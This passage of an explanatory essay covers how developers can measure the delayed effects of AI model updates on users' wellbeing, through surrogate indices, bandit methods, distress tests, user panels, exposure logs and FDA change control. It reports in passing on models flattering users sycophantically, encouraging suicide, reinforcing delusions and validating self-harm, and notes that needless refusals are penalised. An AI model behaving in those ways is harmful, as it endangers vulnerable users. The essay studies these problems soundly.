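A developer can avoid most of the overshoot by tracking its own corrections. It can score a version's warmth on the day of release, but must wait to learn how much warmth is good for people. Suppose the outcomes show that version 0 was 10 points too warm, and warmth has fallen by 6 points since. The current version is probably 4 points too warm, so the developer should correct by 4 points rather than 10. With *g* = 0.6, the error falls from 10 to 4, then 1.6, then 0.6. This works only if the warmth score captures what affected people. If another trait caused the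 harm, the developer will subtract the fall in warmth as progress it hasn't made.

The equation leaves out several things that a real developer would face:

- **Noise.** Surveys have sampling errors, and the developer corrects those too. If the current version is already right but a survey puts it 5 points too warm, *g* = 0.2 makes the next version 1 point too cold.
- **Mixed exposure.** Someone who fills in a questionnaire after twelve weeks has used three versions. If all three count equally, the newer ones give the developer earlier news of its corrections, and the limit on *g* rises from 0.445 to about 0.71. But the developer may also blame the wrong version and correct the wrong behaviour.
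- **Changing targets.** The best level of warmth may itself move, as users get used to assistants or new features arrive. If it moves by 1 point per release in the same direction, the assistant settles 1/*g* points behind. That is 5 points for *g* = 0.2 and 10 points for *g* = 0.1, so the caution that prevents overshoot also leaves the assistant further out of date.

### Choosing between options when rewards are late

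The delay equation assumes that the developer knows which way to correct. Often the developer has to find out which of several options is best, such as a warm, neutral or reserved tone. Computer scientists study this as a bandit problem. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses an option, receives the reward for that option only, and gradually chooses options with higher rewards more often. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option.

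Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, considered rewards that arrive late while the options keep changing. If the change is about as fast as the delay, an algorithm that learns only from the final rewards can't learn at all, because each reward describes a situation that no longer exists. They show that for any such algorithm there is a problem on which its regret is at least of the order of:

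min{*T*, √(*K*(Γ + 1)*T*) + (Γ + 1)*D*}

*T* is the number of decisions, *K* the number of options, Γ the number of changes and *D* the delay. The last term means that the delay sets the algorithm back again after every change. If a developer makes one decision a day for a year, changes the model about every 32 days and waits 84 days for outcomes, (Γ + 1)*D* is about 11 × 84 = 924. That is more than the 365 decisions in the year, so in the worst case the developer learns almost nothing useful. The formula ignores constant factors and is only a rough guide.

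Vernade and colleagues then let the algorithm see an early signal after each choice. In their example, a website recommends a book, sees at once whether someone downloads it, and learns much later whether they read it. The book's popularity may change, but someone who downloads it is always equally likely to read it. The algorithm can therefore use recent data to learn which books people download, and older data to learn what a download is worth. Apart from logarithmic factors, its regret is at most of the order of:

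*T*^(2/3) × (Γ*KS*)^(1/3) + √(*ST*) + *SD*

*S* is the number of different signals. The delay still appears in the term *SD*, but Γ no longer multiplies it. The algorithm has to wait for the late rewards only once, to learn what each signal means.

This advantage depends on a stable link between signal and reward. To test this, Vernade and colleagues let some rewards depend directly on the chosen option, regardless of the signal. Their algorithm still did well when this happened 10% of the time, but it failed when this happened 30% of the time and made the apparently worse option the better one. An ordinary bandit algorithm that ignored the signals found the right option, although this test had no delays or changes to slow it down.

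Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, worked out how much a stable link is worth. With a delay of *d* decisions and ignoring logarithmic factors, the best achievable regret grows as follows:

| Link between early signal and late outcome | Regret |
|---|---|
| Can change arbitrarily | √((*K* + *d*)*T*) |
| Stable | √((*K* + min{*S*, *d*})*T*) |

The first formula is the same as for an algorithm with no early signals. With two options, five possible signals, an 84-day delay and one decision a day for a year, the first formula gives a regret of about 177 and the second about 51, so a stable link between signals and outcomes cuts regret by more than two thirds. With 84 or more possible signals, the benefit disappears because learning what each signal means takes as long as waiting for the outcomes.

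"Can change arbitrarily" describes the worst case, in which the link may change in whatever way hurts the algorithm most. The link between a chatbot user's mood in week two and loneliness in week twelve probably changes less. But a developer who trains its model to improve mood in week two is trying to change one of the two linked measures.

### Early signals at Spotify

Spotify has used early signals successfully on a large scale. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) addresses how to recommend new podcasts that people will keep listening to. Success was measured by the number of days in the next 60 on which a listener played the show, so a newly released podcast had no complete results for two months.

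Their algorithm starts with a range of plausible listening patterns for each show, based on earlier podcasts. It narrows the range every day as listeners return or don't. To make a recommendation, it draws one plausible value for each show and picks the highest, which gives uncertain shows some chance of selection. They proved that its expected regret per recommendation on day *t* is at most:

exp(−VoPF(*t*)) × (the bound for an algorithm that waits for complete results)

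plus a small rounding error. VoPF, the value of progressive feedback, measures how much the early signals reveal about a show's true average reward beyond what the completed results already reveal. If the early signals are useless, VoPF is 0 and the algorithm might as well wait. If they reduce the remaining uncertainty, measured as variance, to a quarter, VoPF is ½ log 4, or about 0.69, and the bound halves.

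The researchers compared several algorithms in simulations based on real listening records for 200 podcasts. One that judged shows only by whether the listener came back the next day kept making poor choices however long it ran, because many shows that people return to once don't become habits. Another waited for the full 60 days of data and did about as badly until the first results came in. The algorithm that used every day's data did almost as well as a hypothetical one that received outcomes without delay.

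Another simulation was closer to AI developers' situation. It offered 60 podcasts at a time and replaced the oldest with a new one every day. The algorithm that waited for complete results did no better than the one that used the next-day proxy, because each show had left the list by the time its results were complete. The algorithm that used every day's data had less than half the regret of either.

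Spotify then ran a two-month test with hundreds of millions of users. For recently released shows, each recommendation seen led to over 50% more days of listening in the next 60 days under the new method than under one that waited for full results. Across all shows the gain was 7%, but people tried slightly fewer of the podcasts they saw, so a developer who tracked only the number of first plays would have judged the new method slightly worse.

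An AI developer would find this hard to copy because the algorithm's success depended on what Spotify had learned from earlier podcasts. When the researchers started it without that knowledge, it did about as badly as waiting. They had fitted its starting assumptions to 200 shows with at least 2,400 listeners each, and their theory assumes that new shows are random draws from the same pool as the old ones. A developer releasing a version every 32 days has only about eleven a year to learn from, and they aren't random draws, because each is meant to differ from the last.

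Spotify can also tell, without asking, whether someone listened today. A developer tracking loneliness has to send questionnaires, which many people won't answer. Days of listening are a kind of engagement, so the results show that a company can predict a habit early, which is easier than predicting whether the habit is good for someone.

### A fast loop and a slow loop

These results suggest using early and late signals for different jobs. Fast proxies guide each release, and late outcomes keep correcting the proxies. For an assistant, the procedure could look like this:

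1. Before a release, the developer scores several candidate versions on proxies, such as flattery in test conversations and the mood of a small group of users after two weeks.
2. It uses a formula fitted to earlier versions to predict each candidate's effect on loneliness after twelve weeks, and releases the one with the best prediction.
3. Twelve weeks later, it surveys people who started with that version.
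4. It refits the formula with the new outcomes and uses the result for the next release.

Statisticians call the formula in step 2 a surrogate index. In the simplest version, which Sigerson and colleagues call an "autosurrogate", the developer measures the same outcome early and multiplies by a conversion factor. If the effects of past versions on loneliness doubled between week two and week twelve, an effect of 0.05 SD at week two becomes a prediction of 0.10 SD. A fuller index combines several proxies:

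predicted outcome = *a* + *b*₁ × flattery + *b*₂ × mood at two weeks + …

There is some evidence that such predictions work over a couple of months. *PROXIMA* (2026) cites an evaluation at Netflix of 200 experiments with 1,098 groups. Predictions from the first 14 days were 95% consistent with outcomes after 63 days. Their precision for launch decisions was 79%, so about one in five launches based on them would have been a mistake. At that rate, an AI developer making eleven releases a year would make about two mistaken ones. Wellbeing is probably harder to predict than use of a streaming service, so the real number could well be higher.

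Training already uses a small version of the two-speed loop. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains a model using a cheap proxy for an expert's judgement. Every few hundred training steps, the researchers collect new answers from the latest version of the model, have the expert grade them, and retrain the proxy on those grades. The proxy is therefore never used on a model very different from those whose answers it was trained on.

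The expert in that work is another AI model, which can grade answers on demand, whereas people can't report on a year of loneliness until the year has passed. By the time twelve-week outcomes arrive, the version they apply to is three releases old, and the developer has been using the uncorrected formula to guide development in the meantime.

The slow loop can also overshoot. If the developer completely rewrites the formula after each batch of outcomes, it may correct the same error in the proxies several times, as in the *g* = 0.6 column. It should either adjust the formula gradually or use the new formula to predict the old version's outcomes before changing the formula again.

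### When a new version raises the proxy by another route

A surrogate index relies on two assumptions, which *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) calls surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that once the proxies are known, knowing which version someone used does not improve the prediction of their later outcome. Comparability means that early and late outcomes are related in the same way in the old data and the new experiment. A new version can violate either assumption even if its proxy scores are excellent.

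Suppose the proxy is how supported people say they feel after two weeks, on a scale from 0 to 100. Versions A, B and C differ only in how useful their advice is. Better advice makes people feel more supported and improves their wellbeing by helping them sort out problems with friends. From these three versions, the developer learns that each extra point on the proxy goes with a gain of 0.01 SD in wellbeing after twelve weeks.

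Version D gives worse advice than C but flatters people. Flattery also makes them feel supported, but every point gained this way lowers later wellbeing by 0.01 SD. In the table, wellbeing is relative to version A:

| Version | Proxy points from advice | Proxy points from flattery | Proxy score | Predicted wellbeing | Actual wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 55 | 0 | 55 | +0.05 SD | +0.05 SD |
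| C | 60 | 0 | 60 | +0.10 SD | +0.10 SD |
| D | 55 | 10 | 65 | +0.15 SD | −0.05 SD |

D has the highest proxy score and the worst outcome. The formula fits the first three versions perfectly, so the developer has no reason to doubt it, and more data on those versions wouldn't help. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) points out that researchers can't directly check the assumption behind such a formula in data that lack either the treatment or the long-term outcome. Data on D's users lack the long-term outcome for their first twelve weeks. Meanwhile the developer releases three more versions, which will probably flatter people too if it keeps choosing the highest proxy scores.

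When D's outcomes arrive, the developer has to refit the formula with flattery as a separate measure. With advice and flattery scored separately, the formula predicts all four outcomes correctly. Without that change, a straight line through all four versions has a slope of −0.002 SD per point, so feeling supported would appear almost unrelated to wellbeing. The developer might then drop the proxy and overlook the next real improvement in advice.

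But only D contains flattery, so the estimate of flattery's effect depends entirely on one version. If D also came with a new voice or a new memory system, either could have caused the harm instead.

A proxy can mislead even when a version affects the late outcome only through that proxy. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that something unmeasured may affect both the early and the late outcome. For instance, people with busy social lives might both feel more supported in week two and be less lonely in week twelve, whatever their chatbot does. A formula fitted to differences between people would attribute to the chatbot benefits that came from their friends. In the worst case, a change improves the early outcome and harms the late one, but the formula still predicts a benefit. Statisticians call this the surrogate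 paradox.

Sigerson and colleagues distinguish indices fitted to observations of people from those fitted to the results of past experiments. The second kind largely avoids the problem with busy social lives, because random assignment balances the groups, but it needs many experiments. An AI developer releasing one new version every 32 days would need 96 years to match the 1,098 groups in the Netflix evaluation. Testing ten variants at each release would still take almost ten years.

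It would therefore make sense to choose variants that separate the proxy's possible causes. In the example, the developer could randomly give some new users version D and others a copy of D with the flattery trained out. The copy would score 10 points lower on the proxy, so a developer relying on early signals would never choose it. If flattery caused the harm, the copy's users would be 0.10 SD better off after twelve weeks, and about 1,600 people per group would be enough to detect the difference.

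## What can be decided at release, before the outcomes are known?

On release day, a developer can know how a new version answers lonely or distressed people, but not how those people will feel three months later. It can decide whether the answers are good enough for release, and it can set up surveys and records to check later whether that decision was right. This preparation has to start before the release, because once users have moved to the new version, it is too late to ask how they felt with the old one.

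### Testing answers to people in distress

Pre-release tests put a version through difficult conversations, and clinicians, or language models given a written rubric, grade its replies. In a scripted test, the testers write all the user's messages in advance. In a simulated one, another language model plays the user and reacts to each reply, so the test can show whether an assistant gives way after ten or fifteen messages.

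OpenAI published unusually detailed results for the GPT-5 update of 3 October 2025, which was meant to help users in distress. More than 170 clinicians had helped, for example by writing ideal answers and rating the model's. The main figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025):

| Area | Weekly users showing signs of it | Fall in undesired answers, real traffic | Fall compared with GPT-4o, graded by experts | Automated test score, August version → October version |
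|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The automated scores are the weakest evidence of improvement, even though they look the most impressive. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which puts the older version at a disadvantage. Suppose two versions each fail independently in 10% of difficult conversations. A test containing only the older version's failures would give it 0% and the newer one about 90%, although neither is better. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the tests for mental health and emotional reliance did not exist when the August version came out, so OpenAI ran them on it afterwards. On two older self-harm tests, scores rose much less, from 87.4% to 93.3% and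 from 80.5% to 89%.

The fall measured in real traffic is better evidence, although OpenAI used the same written definitions of a good answer to train the model and to score it. For self-harm, the fall also reflects other safeguards that OpenAI introduced alongside the model. The experts compared the update with GPT-4o, so their figures don't show how much it improved on the August version. Two experts agreed on only 71% to 77% of answers, compared with about half if they had guessed at random.

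These tests measure the model's responses, not users' later wellbeing. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user prefers talking to AIs over real people, and the model replies that it is there to add to what people give, not to replace them. A clinician can judge that to be a good answer, but it would take months to find out whether such answers lead users to call a friend or to open a more accommodating chatbot.

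Anthropic has published similar tests. In December 2025, it took real conversations about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly, and had newer models continue them partway through. A new model is in much the same position when someone returns to an old chat after an update. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 36%. In a parallel test on older conversations that might have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course 10% of the time and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic attributes this gap to a trade-off between warmth and pushback, and says that Haiku's pushback can feel excessive.

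System instructions can affect an assistant's behavior more than the choice of model does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm in which Claude Opus 4.6 played the user. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout 60% of conversations without system instructions and 94% with the instructions used on the claude.ai website. The five models tested without system instructions ranged only from 54% to 69%.

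Anthropic has updated its multi-turn self-harm tests since 2025, when Opus 4.5 scored 86% without instructions, so a lower score for a later model does not by itself show that Claude has got worse. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI advises against comparing scores between most of its reports because the graders, policies and data change. To compare two versions fairly, a developer has to run both on the same test at about the same time.

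A test run at release also needs enough conversations to detect differences between models. Fable 5.1's 60% has a margin of error of 14 points, so Anthropic's test can't distinguish it from Opus 5's 69%. Detecting a true 9-point difference 80% of the time would take about 440 conversations with each model. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* suggests at least 100 separate items for complex multi-turn tests, enough to detect differences of about 20 points.

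The same guide recommends testing the product people actually use, checking automated graders against human experts, and penalising needless refusals as well as harmful answers. It warns against letting a model grade itself or related models. Similarly, when one Claude model plays the user for another, the simulated user may leave out ways of talking that neither model learned.

### What outside evaluators add

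Outside evaluators can run the same test on many companies' models. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit, simulated over 50,000 conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and scored dozens of models on 14 behaviours. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more lifelike. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that leading models are far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with farewell notes or fiction about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. Some answers recommended seeking support but also supplied the harmful material, so a test that checked only for a helpline number would have passed them.

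Risks that emerge slowly are harder to test for. The Seattle company Mpathic had 50 clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and tested six models. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models mostly avoided dangerous answers but did worse when the signs were subtle or unfolded over a long conversation. Even a model that passed all 300 role plays could fail in up to 1% of similar conversations, which would affect many people if the product had a billion users.

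Fifteen turns is also short compared with three months of daily use. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health) describes another audit, SIM-VAIL, which tested nine chatbots on 30 user profiles in 810 conversations. That averages three conversations per profile with each chatbot, which is enough to compare broad patterns but not to simulate a relationship.

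Developers can still use pre-release tests to decide whether to block a version that handles distress worse than its predecessor, or whether to change the model's instructions. Before launching Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that the model sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping, and added wording to the claude.ai instructions that partly solved the problem. Since withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI has added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard pre-release tests.

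### A standing panel of users

After the release, the developer needs to hear from users whether or not they complain. A standing panel is a group of people who answer the same questionnaires at regular intervals, whatever the developer releases in the meantime. One could work like this:

1. The developer or an outside team recruits 6,000 users and asks permission to link their answers to their usage records.
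2. Every four weeks, the panel answers questions about loneliness, mood, dependence and time with other people. Around each release, a random subset also answers weekly questions about the past few days.
3. The developer supplies a log of the versions each person used, without the text of any conversation.
4. Researchers join the log to the answers with a random code and calculate how much each person used each version between surveys.
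5. Each month, 500 new people replace those who have taken part for a year. Anyone who stops using the assistant stays in the panel until their year is up.

Here is what the joined record might contain for an invented free ChatGPT user in 2026, with loneliness scored from 8 to 32:

| Survey | Loneliness | Messages since last survey | Who answered them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 17 | – | – |
| 1 June | 18 | 240 | GPT-5.5 Instant as released 80%, after the 28 May edit 15%, fallback model 5% |
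| 29 June | 21 | 410 | GPT-5.5 Instant after the 28 May edit 55%, after the 24 June update 15%, fallback model 30% |

A study that relied on OpenAI's release notes would conclude that GPT-5.5 Instant answered all 650 messages. The log shows that a smaller model answered nearly a third of them as this person grew lonelier and wrote more. It doesn't show whether the smaller model contributed to the loneliness.

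If people's scores in consecutive surveys correlate at 0.7, a panel of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an average shift as small as about 0.03 SD from one survey to the next. When everyone changes version together, the panel alone cannot identify the cause of a shift, but a holdback group within it could.

A random panel of 6,000 would be much worse at detecting harm to unusual users. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, so the panel would include about nine of them. Finding 400 would require screening about 267,000 people. The developer could use an automated classifier to find them, but if it caught 90% of attached users and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, only about 12% of the people it flagged would be attached. Researchers would still have to check with a questionnaire. Recruiting people based on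 their private conversations would also require their clear consent.

Funding for both kinds of research has recently grown. In August 2026, Anthropic announced $5 million in grants for independent wellbeing research, mainly open-source tests of models. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* offers the same amount for research on how AI affects the lives of 13- to 17-year-olds. A panel would fit the OpenAI programme better because it tracks people rather than models' answers.

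### The minimum record

Researchers can't reconstruct an exposure history unless someone recorded it at the time. Six items are essential:

| Item | What to record | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact weights and settings behind the public name | Did two people using the same named model have the same one? |
| System instructions | The full text, with the date of every edit | Did behaviour change because of new weights or new wording? |
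| Routing | Which model answered each message | Which model replied when the user was in distress? |
| Memory state | Whether memory was on, what kinds of detail it held, and when the user cleared it | Did stored details make the new version behave differently with long-standing users? |
| Dates | When this user received each version and heard about each retirement | Did the user's mood fall before the switch or after it? |
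| Amount of use | Messages and time spent with each version | Did people who used a version more change more? |

The gap between 60% and 94% for Fable 5.1 shows how misleading it would be to record only the weights. Anthropic publishes its instructions for claude.ai, so outsiders can compare versions. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, found that the Fable 5 instructions let Claude end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning, and that the Fable 5.1 instructions no longer encourage this. Someone whose conversations stopped ending this way might think the model itself had become more patient, when the instructions had changed.

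Users can't supply the routing record themselves. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in September 2025 that ChatGPT will name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). But the model can change with each message, and few people would keep asking, especially in a crisis.

Memory needs its own entry in the log because it can affect safety as well as tone. In a review of Claude for teenagers, Common Sense Media (2026) tested the assistant with memory on and off. OpenAI now has a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, so two people who send the same message to the same version may get different answers because of what they wrote in earlier conversations. The log should also record whether this safeguard was active.

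Such records would be cheap to keep. At 100 bytes a day for each of a billion users, they would take up about 37 terabytes a year, which would fit on a few hard drives. Privacy is a bigger obstacle. Even without any text from the chats, a record that OpenAI's system had moved someone to a model for sensitive conversations would suggest that the person was distressed. The developer could keep detailed logs only for panel members who had agreed to it, and keep the dates and texts of its own changes for everyone.

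### Change control for medical software

Medical regulators already have a procedure for software that changes after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan together with a device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a fresh submission for each one. Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, sets out its three parts:

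- The **description of modifications** lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and how the changed software should perform.
- The **modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them.
- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together.

For a depression chatbot, a plan might allow retraining to recognise crises better if the new version passes a fixed set of tests. Starting to diagnose bipolar disorder would change the chatbot's intended use and generally need a new review.

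Deciding which test results are good enough is difficult, as the October 2025 GPT-5 update shows. Scores rose in 12 of OpenAI's 13 categories of disallowed content, but the extremism score fell from 93.3% to 92.5%. On a test of factual questions, the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. A plan that forbade any decline would have blocked an update that probably helped people in crisis. A plan that allowed declines of up to one point would have accepted the extremism score but still blocked the update because of the made-up answers.

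Generative models make it hard to describe changes in advance. At a meeting of the FDA's digital health advisers in November 2025, Guerrieri asked how specific a plan could be for this technology, what limits it should set on automatic updates, and how manufacturers should tell users about them. The law firm Venable (2025) calls changes in the underlying models the central regulatory challenge. A company that builds a therapy chatbot on someone else's model may have 60 days' notice before that model becomes unavailable, and the replacement may not exist yet when the company writes its plan.

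FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that another speaker, Diana Zuckerman of a health research centre, thought it nearly impossible to evaluate systems that change constantly, especially for an understaffed agency. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen wanted manufacturers to analyse changes in behaviour before approval instead of leaving them to later monitoring. Two speakers from MIT asked the FDA to require access for independent researchers, who could then simulate crises on the current version at any time.

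By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that used AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health. It doesn't appear to have issued rules specific to the latter since, so the general guidance on change control plans, which Hogan Lovells dates to August 2025, is still the main reference in 2026.

General assistants mostly fall outside this system because US law defines a device by its intended use. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) explains that software counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, but not if it only encourages a healthy lifestyle unrelated to any disease. At the start of the November meeting, the chair excluded broadly available AI tools from the discussion. Anthropic's statement that Claude "is not intended to diagnose or treat any medical condition" closely follows the law's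 wording.

Zuckerman objected that a vulnerable person can move from mild problems to a crisis while using the same wellness app, and the same is true of ChatGPT. By contrast, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellbeing chatbot, argued that existing rules were enough for low-risk products. A developer of a general assistant could adopt change control voluntarily by publishing the tests and limits for its next updates beforehand, so that outsiders could see whether it had released a version that failed them. Even a strict plan would mostly check the assistant's behaviour, though, unless it also required follow-up of users.

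### Slower releases or longer support?

A developer could make wellbeing easier to measure by releasing less often. If each default model lasted a year, researchers could measure twelve-week outcomes long before the next version and begin to see slower effects. Users would lose familiar models less often, but they might become more attached to each one, as some did to GPT-4o.

Delaying a safer version exposes users to harm it would have prevented. OpenAI's estimates imply that 150,000 of every 100 million weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose one in ten of those 150,000 got an undesired answer each week before the October 2025 update, and the update prevented 65% of these cases. Waiting twelve weeks to measure wellbeing would then have led to about 117,000 more cases. Transluce also found that older models were more likely to encourage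 suicide or reinforce delusions. But a delay protects users when the update is more harmful than the version it replaces, as the withdrawn GPT-4o update was.

A more practical compromise is for an AI developer to support one version a year for longer while continuing to update its default. Makers of operating systems often do this with certain releases, which get security fixes for years but few new features. At one release every 32 days, supporting every version for a year would mean running about twelve at once. Supporting one version from each year would add only one or two to the default. Those versions would still take computing power from newer models, and their users would miss improvements in accuracy and usefulness.

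The long-supported version would also need safety fixes, and each fix would make it a new version in the sense used here. Making a short, dated edit to the instructions would disturb a study less than changing the weights, although Fable 5.1's results show that instructions can change behaviour a great deal. For a fair comparison, the developer would have to assign some users to the long-supported version at random.

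### Responsibility after retirement

Legal disputes can outlast the model that caused them. Axios reports that OpenAI, Google and others face several lawsuits over people who killed themselves after discussing suicide with AI systems, and that Florida has sued OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI over his conversations with GPT-4o. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, they claimed in their filing that GPT-5's system card revealed inadequate testing for dangerous behaviour. GPT-5 came out four months after Raine's death, so the case about GPT-4o came to include a document about a later model.

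In such cases, saved conversations can show what the assistant wrote and when. A claim that a version made someone gradually lonelier would need the person's whole exposure history and evidence of how that version affected other people. New tests of old versions could provide part of that evidence if the company still has the weights. Companies may be reluctant to run these tests because a score like the August version's 27% could later appear in court, even though OpenAI warns that its error rates on hard cases don't represent ordinary use.

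Current law mainly covers records about models. The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date, including test results. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice agree to keep earlier versions of this documentation for ten years after a model's release. Neither seems to require a company to record which version of a model each user had. In the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, but someone harmed slowly may not sue until after the company has deleted the logs.
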